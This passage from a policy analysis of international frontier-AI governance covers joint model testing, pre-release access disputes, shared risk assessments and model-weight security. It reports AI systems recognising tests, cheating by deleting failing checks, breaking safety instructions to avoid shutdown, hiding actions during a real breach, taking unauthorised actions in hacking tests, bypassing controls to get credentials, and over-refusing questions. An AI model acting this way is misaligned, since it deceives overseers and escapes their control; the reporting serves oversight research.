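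An agent could fail without doing harm, so the figures are less alarming than they look. The markers also failed agents for refusing harmless requests and, in some tasks, for being unable to use their tools. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks ended in a technical failure of this kind. A single pass rate didn't distinguish dangerous agents from incompetent ones, and Seah and colleagues recommend separate rates for different kinds of task.

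Incompetence can also make a model look safer than it is. In Farsi, the agents often began a harmful task but only partly finished it, because they couldn't operate the translated tools. The Canadian team that studied these results expects the agents to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable. This is a good reason to repeat safety tests on each new model, even when its predecessor did well.

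Judge models were worse at marking agents than at marking chat. One model's marks differed from the human markers' in 15 to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other's in 23 to 41%. Both models were usually too lenient. The human markers also sometimes disagreed with one another, for example about whether it is safe for an agent to send a patient's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. The members learned to settle such questions before marking.

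### What changed a hacking score?

The British, European and Australian testers gave two open models 79 fairly easy hacking puzzles and 40 professional-level ones, with ten attempts at each. They then varied one setting at a time to see which settings affected the results.

The choice of puzzles mattered far more than any setting. In one set of runs, the stronger model succeeded in about 68% of its attempts at the easier puzzles and about 11% at the harder ones. A higher temperature worsened one model's performance but barely affected the other's. Attempting each task up to about five times made the result more certain, but further attempts added little.

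Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. That probably doesn't apply to newer models such as GPT-5.3 Codex, which gained a lot from a higher limit in the Lyptus study. Testers who kept the 2025 limit would badly underestimate that model, so they need to recheck the limit for each generation of models.

Some failures were the testers' fault. The prompt for one puzzle named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was "encrypt.py", and this mistake alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. A better model might have worked around these faults, but the published success rates may still be too low, which in a test of dangerous abilities is worse than being too high.

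### A guide that stops short of the hardest tests

The Network's July 2026 guide draws on these lessons. It covers margins of error, logs, judge models and cheating. Cheating has become a practical problem, with models looking up benchmark answers online and deleting checks that their code was failing. The guide recommends cutting off internet access where a task doesn't need it and using software to scan the logs for cheating.

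But the guide covers only existing automated tests, mostly of what a model can do. It leaves out agents, attacks on safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, trials of whether a model helps people do something they otherwise couldn't, and how to interpret results. Those subjects matter most for misuse and loss of control. The members' starting point was sensible, because new testing bodies will probably run automated tests first. Still, the guide appeared 20 months after the Network was founded, and in that time models went from solving none of AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles to solving most of them.

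The Network's exercises were also not tied to any decision, because no member had agreed to do anything if a model failed. In a paper published alongside the guide, the French institute INESIA advises testers with limited resources to start by asking what decision a result will inform and what result would change it.

### Testing before release

At Bletchley in 2023, governments and companies agreed to work together to test the next generation of models for dangers to national security, safety and society, before and after release, according to the UK Government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*. Sunak argued that companies should not "mark their own homework". Governments would share results with other countries "where relevant".

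The American and British institutes first tested models together in late 2024, starting with an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1. Each institute ran its own tests of the models' abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and they published their findings jointly. Running different tests covers more than repeating the same ones, but makes it harder for each institute to catch the other's mistakes.

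President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 calling for a voluntary framework that would let the American government access the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). In August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that officials had finished the framework on time. It tests whether a model can carry out cyberattacks.

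Testing may not be entirely voluntary in practice. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and did not let them return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Companies that have seen this happen to a rival may not feel free to refuse a test.

Outsiders can't judge the tests because the government has not published the framework. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that groups from both the left and the right asked for its release in September. Without the framework, other countries don't know what a model has to do to pass, so an American result is of limited use to them.

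Foreign testers can also lose all access. The June export order barred all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic complied by shutting the models down for everyone. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, assessed how openly the company had reported its tests. No outside user could check those reports against the models during the shutdown.

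Britain had a similar problem in September, when Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release and the government had no power to require it. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the decision worried officials in Whitehall and at AISI. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that some feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies, but it had no confirmed explanation from Anthropic.

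The British arrangement continues despite one refusal. OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch in November, and Anthropic still works with the institute on other research. But a company can withdraw access just when a new model makes that access most valuable.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

Rival companies can also test each other's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI ran its safety tests on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic ran its own on several OpenAI models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o3. Each company relaxed some of its safeguards for the other, and both published their findings that August.

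OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, apparently because they were unsure of the answers. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused far less often but gave more wrong answers. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with harmful requests, while o3 behaved as well as or better than the Claude models in many of the tests.

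The exercise showed that competitors can criticise each other's models in public without a government organising it. A rival also has the skill to find faults and a commercial reason to look for them. But all the models were already on the market, so the tests could not have prevented a bad release. Each company knew its own models better than its competitor's, which made a fair comparison difficult.

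### Testers depend on the companies

Even generous access may not give evaluators the evidence to settle a question. *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), from the American think tank Brookings, examines how to get useful results now that leading companies have promised to let outside evaluators into their operations.

Access to non-public material can help outside reviewers check a company's safety reasoning, as METR's work at Anthropic shows. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed part of a report in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. Anthropic gave the reviewers non-public material, and they publicly concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

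For its next report, METR spent 11 weeks studying how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The report came out on 5 November with parts removed. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons business and technology committee, wrote to Anthropic asking for the full text or a reason for each cut, according to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026).

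Anthropic refused to hand over the redacted passages. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) replied for the company on 4 December that the passages were commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. Anthropic broadly accepted METR's findings, including that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate. It also conceded that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work".

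Later that day, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026) asked for a confidential copy by 11 December and argued that Anthropic's reasoning added to concerns that companies put competition ahead of public safety. The request is reasonable. Anthropic objected to competitors seeing the material, and a confidential copy would largely meet that objection if the committee could keep the text secret. Without that copy, the public has to trust that the company did not cut anything that would change METR's conclusions.

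Voluntary access doesn't help when a company refuses, and a legal right of access would still leave room for voluntary arrangements. Supporters of voluntary access can argue that it has produced most of the public evidence so far, and that companies may share more when they don't fear a penalty. That is probably true of ordinary cooperation.

### Models may behave differently when tested

A test predicts real behaviour only if the model acts the same way in the test as in real use. In the Network's agent exercise, some agents appeared to realise that they were in a simulation. One created false personal data for an official form while advising that people should use "such simulations responsibly and ethically". In English alone, the markers noticed at least seven such cases across the two models.

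A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, and NAAIMES says researchers do not yet know how to measure this. If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, more tests of the same kind will make people more confident in a wrong conclusion about how it behaves otherwise.

Testers can respond by making the test more realistic. In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, the UK AI Security Institute simulated a model working inside an AI company. It rebuilt the tools of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, because a ready-made simulator had produced suspiciously convenient tools and replies that looked fake. This makes the test harder to spot, but a more capable model might still spot it.

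Realistic tests also carry risks, so they need to seem real to the model without letting it affect the outside world. In August AISI disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its hacking tests. The institute changed its procedures as a result, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026).

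### A failed attempt proves little

A model that breaks into a network once has the ability to do so, but a capable model may fail a test because the testers used a poor prompt, the wrong tools or too few attempts.

A few failed attempts are weak evidence that a model's success rate is low. A model that fails ten times out of ten could still have a true success rate as high as 26%, because a model with that rate would fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). A hundred straight failures lower that limit to about 3%. But an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts at a 3% success rate should still expect about 30 successes.

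These limits also apply only to the set-up the testers used. In the pilot's reading test, a better prompt added nine points without any change to the model. The usual response is to give testers plenty of time and computing power, remove the model's safeguards, and leave a margin below any danger threshold. Testers are then less likely to miss an ability, but they still could. A good result is therefore a reason to keep testing, and doesn't prove that the model is safe.

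Tests can also stop detecting improvements in models, as the MMLU exam did. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported in September that Anthropic's clearest evaluations no longer registered gains in its models' abilities.

### Some results are too dangerous to publish

A detailed report on how a model helped design a weapon could help somebody build one. Publishing the test questions also spoils the test, because the next model may learn the answers in training. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), the Canadian institute argues that testers should give readers enough information to understand and trust a result. It accepts that they should hold back some details, such as questions about biological weapons or successful ways around safeguards.

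That works well for the public, who mostly need the conclusion, the method and the margin of error, but another government may need the withheld details to repeat the test or prepare a defence. Institutes could share them confidentially, but a government may keep a finding about hacking even from close allies if its own intelligence services could use it. The Network's published exercises have largely avoided the problem by using public benchmarks and subjects such as school maths and fraud. None of them covers biological weapons, one of the two dangers that most worried the signatories at Bletchley.

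## How do countries reach a shared assessment of the risks?

A test shows what one model did under one set of conditions. Governments also have to judge how dangerous frontier AI is overall, and those that disagree are unlikely to accept the same burdens.

Suppose two governments are considering a joint rule that would delay the most dangerous models and cost each government $10 billion. Each thinks a catastrophe would cost it $2 trillion. One believes the rule would lower the chance of a catastrophe by 1 percentage point, which is worth $20 billion to it, so it wants to sign. The other believes the rule would lower the chance by only 0.1 percentage points, which is worth $2 billion, so it refuses.

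A shared assessment can give countries agreed facts, such as what today's models can do, and an agreed range of uncertainty. For example, experts from both countries might conclude that the rule would lower the risk by between 0.3 and 1.5 points, worth $6 billion to $30 billion. The rule pays for itself at 0.5 points, so even with the same estimate, a cautious government could sign while a less cautious one waits. The governments therefore also need to agree on when to act, for example once the upper estimate passes 1 point.

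Countries have made good progress on facts and some on uncertainty, but almost none on when to act.

### The International AI Safety Report

On the second day of the Bletchley summit, the countries present agreed to support an independent "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). The interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), came out in May 2024. Bengio explained in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* that more than 70 experts contributed, including 32 nominated by the participating countries.

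The first full edition followed in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, under the title *International AI Safety Report*. Yoshua Bengio chaired the team of more than 30 people who wrote the second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The team summarised existing research and ran no new tests. It sent early drafts to specialists, then a combined draft to senior scientists, companies, civil society groups and an advisory panel of government nominees.

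Those nominees came from 29 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations. The countries included China, India and Saudi Arabia, but not the United States. American researchers helped write and review the text, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI also reviewed it. No Chinese developer is listed among the industry reviewers.

Governments could comment on the draft but not veto it, because the writers had full discretion over the content. This protects the findings from diplomatic bargaining. It also means that a government can nominate a reviewer without accepting any of the findings.

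Bengio and colleagues found that criminals were using AI for scams, fraud and blackmail, although nobody had good figures on how often. Evidence that AI was being used in real cyberattacks had grown, including in attacks by groups linked to states. Several companies had released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices build biological weapons, though the tests had not shown that they would.

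The paper classes loss of control as a malfunction, alongside ordinary unreliability. Its most relevant finding is that models more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, so developers could miss a dangerous ability before release. According to the paper, progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically, for instance if AI begins to speed up AI research. A government that accepts this range has to prepare for all three outcomes.

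The second edition is narrower than the first. It concentrates on risks that arise at the frontier and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, partly because the UN had set up a panel with a wider remit.

Its mandate also excludes policy recommendations. Bengio wrote in 2024 that the interim report made none "as requested", and the 2026 edition follows the same rule. The report can describe how capability thresholds work, but it doesn't advise governments to adopt one or suggest where to set it. This restriction probably makes it easier for countries with opposing policies to take part, but it also leaves the most widely supported assessment of frontier risks without an agreed point at which governments should act.

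### The UN panel and the Geneva dialogue

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members to three-year terms (The Standard, *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*). There were more than 2,600 candidates from 140 countries (eWeek, *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’*). The co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, who is from the Philippines. The United States and China have two members each, and Russia and Iran have one each, but all members serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments.

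The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and a comprehensive one is due in 2027. The preliminary report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). It covers much more than frontier AI, including jobs, education, human rights, child safety and the environment.

The panel is blunter about misuse and control than the February report. Its members wrote that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". They found that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. In laboratory tests, some systems had broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. These tests show that the behaviour is possible, but they do not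 measure how common it is in ordinary use.

The panel also found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models themselves. A shared assessment may be the only detailed one they can get that doesn't come from a company or a foreign government.

Like Bengio's team, the panel may inform policy but not prescribe it. Its main audience is the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments first held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The panel's preliminary report was meant to give them a common scientific starting point, but it came out only five days before the meeting. The second dialogue will be held in New York in May 2027 and will be based on the panel's next annual report, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page.

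Salvaggio (2026) objects in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that the panel's definition of AI describes machine systems that perceive, learn and act but does not mention the people who build them. Salvaggio argues that policies based on the definition could make the same omission. The objection has some force, since a safety duty has to apply to someone. But the panel also wrote that only a handful of actors have trained frontier models, and that design and deployment decisions are the primary drivers of harm, so governments can work out whom to regulate if they look beyond the definition.

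The panel can also publish short "thematic briefs" between annual reports. The first, released on 21 September, covers the breach of Hugging Face's systems that summer by AI agents that OpenAI was testing. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the findings. Bengio said that researchers had long warned of three conditions for loss of control: an AI system has a goal its developers did not intend, it is capable of pursuing that goal, and its surroundings allow it to. In this incident, all three occurred together in a real system.

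The brief gives two explanations. The immediate one is that people neglected basic cybersecurity. The more serious one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety rules and hide what they are doing. Better passwords would help with the first problem but not solve the second. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. This is a useful example of agreed uncertainty because it gives governments no excuse to dismiss the risk because it is unproven.

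### How does the view from China differ?

In November 2026 the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, published *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, the first in a planned annual series on frontier AI. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) led the work. Ó hÉigeartaigh is at Cambridge, but the people who wrote the text work at Chinese institutions. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax were among the contributors. The text is a good guide to what researchers and companies close to Chinese policy are willing to publish together, though it is not an official Chinese position.

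Qiao and colleagues sort the risks into five areas:

- misuse and crime;
- false or manipulated information;
- damage to critical systems;
- slower effects on society, such as those on jobs and education;
- catastrophic and existential risks, mainly loss of control, deception, self-replication and the spread of dangerous abilities.

They consider the first three most pressing because these already cause considerable harm. They write that catastrophic risks could have far-reaching consequences, but that the conditions that might trigger them are "insufficiently understood".

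The international report led by Bengio and the Chinese-led report agree on much of this. Both treat misuse as a present danger and the worst outcomes as serious but uncertain, and both accept that progress could quickly change their assessments. They differ mainly in emphasis. The international report concentrates on risks that arise at the frontier, including those with little evidence so far, while the Chinese-led report gives priority to harms that have already happened. The Chinese-led report also defines the frontier more broadly, to include specialised models, robots and groups of cooperating agents.

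A more important difference is that Qiao and colleagues make recommendations. Where consequences may be widespread and hard to reverse, they want developers to test for dangerous abilities before deployment, set capability thresholds in advance, and have ways to shut a system down or return it to an earlier version. They also call for countries to coordinate their evaluations, check one another's safety commitments, and share incident reports.

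So they do not treat uncertainty about catastrophe as a reason to oppose precautions. They go further here than the February report was allowed to. However, their executive summary does not specify a level for any threshold. MiniMax, one of the contributors, joined the Seoul commitments after the summit but by December 2025 had not published the safety framework those commitments call for.

The same report compares how ready 24 countries are to govern frontier AI, using public information up to the end of August 2026. Most did fairly well on institutions and worse on testing, verification and accountability. At most seven countries (fewer than 30%) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing information about near misses. Countries without such arrangements have little fresh evidence to contribute to a shared assessment.

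### AISI's letter of 29 November 2026

One government can assess a risk much faster than 30 can. AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, signed its four-page letter to Andy Burnham. Burnham received it on a Sunday, quoted it to a parliamentary committee on the Monday and had it published that afternoon.

The directors' main conclusion was that "on the current course" AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. According to Self (2026), in *Burnham*, they believed this but remained "highly uncertain". They also warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might appear only after it had begun.

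The evidence included measurements by the AI Security Institute (AISI) of the length of hacking task that AI could complete on its own. This length had been doubling every eight months, but by February the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models released since then were improving faster still (Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*). AISI had earlier analysed two years of its test results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

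The directors also cited evidence that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this was speeding up development. AISI can measure hacking ability in its own tests, but it depends largely on what companies are willing to show it about their internal work. The faster trend in hacking supports part of the directors' conclusion, but the claim that control will not keep pace rests on the lack of reliable evidence that present safety techniques will work on much stronger systems. The directors were right to hedge, because this lack of evidence justifies concern but is a weak basis for predicting that control will fall behind.

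Some of that hedging disappeared within a day. In the letter, the directors called it highly uncertain whether AI could build more capable AI without any human involvement. The transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) shows that Burnham read this passage aloud and then added that the prospect appeared to have "come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times attributed his addition to the letter, so readers could easily mistake the prime minister's view for a finding by Britain's testers.

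Burnham also told the committee that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. This suggests that the rise in real attacks, which experts were still waiting for earlier that month, may have begun. But reports may also have increased because victims became more likely to look for signs of AI.

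### How independent, and how fast?

The four assessments make different compromises:

| | Who writes it | What governments do | How often | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Independent team of over 30 | 29 countries nominate reviewers | About once a year | Risks at the frontier |
| UN panel | 40 members serving as individuals | The General Assembly appoints members but does not approve the text | Yearly, with briefs in between | All non-military AI |
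| World Internet Conference report | Writers at Chinese institutions, one co-lead in Britain | No approval of the text | Yearly | Frontier AI outside the military |
| AISI's letter | Directors of a British government body | The prime minister receives it and decides to publish | When needed | Frontier abilities and control |

The UN panel has the broadest political backing and a sensible way to respond to developments between reports. AISI is the fastest and has its own test results, but it is a British body, and a foreign government may suspect that its advice suits British policy. The February report is the most useful for frontier policy because it is more detailed than the letter and more focused than the UN's work.

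Agreement between these assessments is weaker evidence than it seems, because some of the same people worked on more than one. Bengio chairs the international report and co-chairs the UN panel. Two other members of that panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the February report. Zeng Yi, who co-led the Chinese-led report, was China's nominee for the interim report of 2024, and Malcolm Murray of SaferAI contributed to both the February and November texts. The overlap helps experts from rival countries use the same terms and trust one another. But if they share a mistake, another report by the same group may repeat it.

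### Why the assessments go out of date

Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. When task length doubles every d months, it grows over t months by a factor of:

growth = 2^(t/d)

With a doubling time of eight months, half an hour becomes about 1 hour 25 minutes after a year. With five months, it becomes about 2 hours 40 minutes, and with four months, the fastest rate the UN panel cites for software tasks, it becomes four hours. A government that relied on the half-hour figure until the next edition could underestimate the models by a factor of up to eight. The research in a report is also some months old by the time the report is published.

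A report can become outdated even sooner. Two months after the February edition, Mythos Preview became the first model to take over AISI's simulated company network.

Trends stay useful for longer than snapshots because a minister who knows the doubling time can update the figure themselves. Publishing a range for each trend could also help. But the doubling time can itself change, and AISI's letter shows that it had shortened.

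More frequent updates would also have drawbacks. Nominees from thirty governments can't carefully review a full report every month, and fast work is more likely to contain errors. The UN panel released its September brief as an "advance unedited version". An annual report with quick briefs on particular dangers is probably the best available compromise, and it would work better if the briefs included new test results from several countries.

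### Evidence that governments and companies keep secret

A public report can draw only on evidence that someone is willing to publish. The UN panel and the World Internet Conference group both leave out military AI, and Bengio's team works from existing research. Intelligence services probably hold some of the most important evidence about state hackers, stolen models and weapons programmes. If a government warns of a danger but cannot disclose its evidence, its partners may suspect it of exaggerating or of trying to hold back their companies for commercial reasons.

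Companies also keep secrets. At the November hearing, Liam Byrne asked Burnham about the evidence that Anthropic had removed from METR's report on its research. How much AI is speeding up AI development matters a great deal to the question of control, but anyone writing a shared assessment has to work without the removed evidence.

Governments could let a few cleared experts from different countries see the secret material and publish only their conclusions. That would be easier among allies than between the United States and China, where trust is most needed.

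### Does AI need its own climate panel?

People often compare these bodies with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN organisations founded in 1988. The IPCC also summarises existing research and avoids prescribing policy. An important difference is that the IPCC's member governments approve the summary of each major report line by line.

Line-by-line approval is slow and can soften the wording, but it makes the findings hard for a government to disown afterwards. None of the AI assessments creates that kind of obligation. However, the IPCC takes five to eight years to produce a full set of reports. This pace works for climate science because the main findings change slowly. Under the same procedure for frontier AI, the models described in a report would have left the market long before the report was approved.

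Much of the evidence on frontier AI comes from models that a few companies own, and those companies can withdraw access. For climate change, by contrast, scientists in many countries can measure temperatures and carbon dioxide themselves and compare their records.

The IPCC's treatment of uncertainty is easier to copy. The IPCC uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%. When AISI's directors wrote that AI "could" outpace control and that they were highly uncertain, one minister might have taken this to mean a 5% chance and another a 50% chance. Experts may be unable to justify a precise probability, but they could give a range and state what evidence would change it. Two governments would then at least know whether they disagreed about how large the risk is or about how much risk to accept.

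The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assesses the science, but governments decide when to act. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, they used that science to compare the effects of different limits on warming and set a goal of holding it well below 2°C. AI has no single measure as widely accepted as global temperature, so negotiators would need separate thresholds for hacking, biological weapons and loss of control. Agreeing on a limit does not ensure action, since global emissions still rose over the decade after the Paris Agreement.

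Scientists could estimate the risk at different levels of model capability and leave governments to decide which level to accept. They might report, for example, one range of risk for a model that helps a fifth of novices through a laboratory exercise and another for a model that helps half of them. Choosing between those levels means weighing lives against the benefits of the technology, which neither Bengio's team nor the UN panel has a mandate to do. Some proposals may come soon, because the Prime Minister's Office has promised that AISI will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

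## How can frontier models be protected from theft and hostile use across borders?

The safeguards on a closed frontier model work only while its developer keeps the weights private. A thief who copies the weights can train away the model's refusals and use it without being monitored.

A theft in one country undermines restraint in all of them. Suppose five developers in three countries each agree to withhold any model that can break into power grids. A thief would only have to steal the least protected of the five models, and the other four developers' precautions would no longer matter much.

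Hostile users may not need to steal a model if they can get access to it under a false name. Developers and governments therefore have to protect the weights from theft and screen out dangerous customers, while still getting the models to people who can use them for defence.

### How a developer can lose a model

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues wrote the best-known study of the problem, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), for the American research institute RAND. They identified 38 distinct ways to attack, and estimated how feasible each would be for attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states, according to a summary by the security company Irregular, *Securing AI Model Weights*. Irregular's chief executive was one of the co-authors. In general terms, a developer can lose a model in four ways:

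- **Outside intrusion.** Hackers enter the company's network and work their way towards the machines that hold the weights.
- **Insiders.** An employee copies the weights or helps someone else do it. Spies may bribe or blackmail staff, or get one of their own people hired.
- **Suppliers.** Attackers tamper with equipment or software that the company uses, or go through a contractor that has access.
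- **Copying through outputs.** A rival sends the model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. The copy is usually weaker than the original, but the rival needs only ordinary customer accounts.

The RAND study's lead author also includes armed break-ins and military takeover among the physical threats (Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*).

AI agents may be a new kind of insider risk, and Microsoft wants companies to treat them as one by limiting their access to what the task requires and enforcing those limits with controls outside the model. *Microsoft's AI safety framework treats AI agents as insider risks* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the company's own Azure SRE Agent bypassed controls to obtain credentials and stored them where it shouldn't have. An agent that can do this could also help an outsider reach a model's weights, or copy them itself.

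The weights of a frontier model can fit on a pocket-sized drive. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes. Over a connection of one gigabit a second, the weights could be copied out in under two hours. If the company capped outgoing traffic from the machines holding the weights at a hundredth of that speed, the theft would take more than seven days, giving security staff a fair chance of noticing. The cap would not protect copies kept elsewhere. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that researchers' own machines and laptops sometimes still hold weights, but expects companies to scale this back.

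Research know-how is even harder to contain. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give away a valuable training method. It identifies 44 ways to attack such knowledge and proposes a separate set of five security levels for it. A stolen method takes longer to exploit than stolen weights, which can be used the same day, because the thief still needs chips, data and time to train a model.

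### RAND's five security levels

Nevo and colleagues also proposed five security levels for weights, each defined by the attackers it should withstand:

| Level | Attackers it should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those agencies |

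This scale would suit an international agreement because governments could require SL4 for any model above a capability threshold and let each company work out how to reach it. Someone would still have to check each company's security, because a lack of detected break-ins doesn't show that the company could stop a foreign intelligence agency.

Even the top security level does not guarantee protection. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a first attempt to turn that level into detailed requirements, defines it as security that "could plausibly thwart" such operations. It also calls for standards designed for AI data centres that let researchers work productively, which is sensible, since staff tend to find ways round rules that make their jobs too difficult.

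Nevo argues that market forces alone won't produce enough security, although companies have strong reasons to protect their property. An invented example shows one reason why. A theft would cost a company $5 billion and everyone else $100 billion, and the company could cut the yearly chance of theft from 5% to 1% by spending $500 million a year. That reduction is worth only $200 million a year to the company (4% of $5 billion), so the spending isn't worthwhile for it, but the reduction is worth $4.2 billion a year when everyone's losses are counted. A government can require or subsidize the spending, but if only one government does so, thieves can turn to developers in other countries.

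### What happened at OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026?

On 30 September, OpenAI found a recording device hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a conference-room television. Federal agents arrested one of its engineers on 9 October, and prosecutors charged the engineer with trying to intercept conversations, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). OpenAI had fired the engineer and said it had no indication that the engineer had taken model weights, source code or customer data.

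Later that month the security start-up Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. The agents worked under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for finding flaws, and entered through third-party sales and administration software. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026) lists salary details, meeting records and staff chats about advanced models among the data they reached.

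Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion but said the researchers had not touched its model weights or its AI systems' code. A spokesperson added that Cathedral had first tried and failed for several days to break into Anthropic's own software, and that monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. The company accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger and breaking the programme's rules. Cathedral, which sells security tools and so benefits from alarm, replied that it had minimised its access to data. Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings and thought that the problem was real and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

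Neither company found that anyone had taken weights, which is somewhat reassuring, but a company may not notice a skilled theft. In both cases, the exposed material was mostly what people said and wrote, which is how research know-how leaks. The conference room had no camera when somebody installed the device, and the weak point at Anthropic was ordinary office software. A developer could therefore guard its weights very well and still lose the methods behind its next model.

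### Checking who rents the computers

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government require companies that rent out computing power to find out who their customers are, as banks must before moving money. Such checks would help the government see who is developing frontier AI. They would also help close a loophole in export controls that may let buyers who cannot import advanced chips rent them in someone else's data centre.

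In July 2023, Microsoft promised to support customer checks (Microsoft, 2023). The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026) reports that the company's president, Brad Smith, called for them again on 8 December 2026, when American lawmakers were already asking whether Chinese companies could get computing power through US cloud providers.

The newer proposal, Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), covers risky model access as well as computing power, and calls for governments to agree on a common baseline with four main parts:

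- **Triggers.** Countries use the same signs to decide when a provider must look at a customer more closely.
- **Identity checks.** The provider verifies the customer and the "beneficial owner", the person who ultimately controls it.
- **Monitoring.** The provider keeps watching for stolen accounts, attempts to evade the checks and serious misuse after it has granted access.
- **Records.** The provider keeps evidence of what it checked, and can share information through protected channels.

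Suppose a customer wants to train a model with 9.6 × 10^25 operations, and the agreed trigger is 10^25. The customer sets up ten companies, each of which orders 9.6 × 10^24 operations, just below the trigger. A provider that checks only the names on the contracts, and not who owns the companies, will see ten medium-sized customers instead of one very large one. If the ten companies go to ten different providers, nobody will notice unless the providers can compare their records.

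KBY Technologies' *Microsoft AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) reports that Microsoft models the checks on anti-money-laundering rules and would extend the checks to intermediaries. Otherwise, a reseller could pass a check honestly and then sell access to somebody who would have failed it.

### What can one lax country do?

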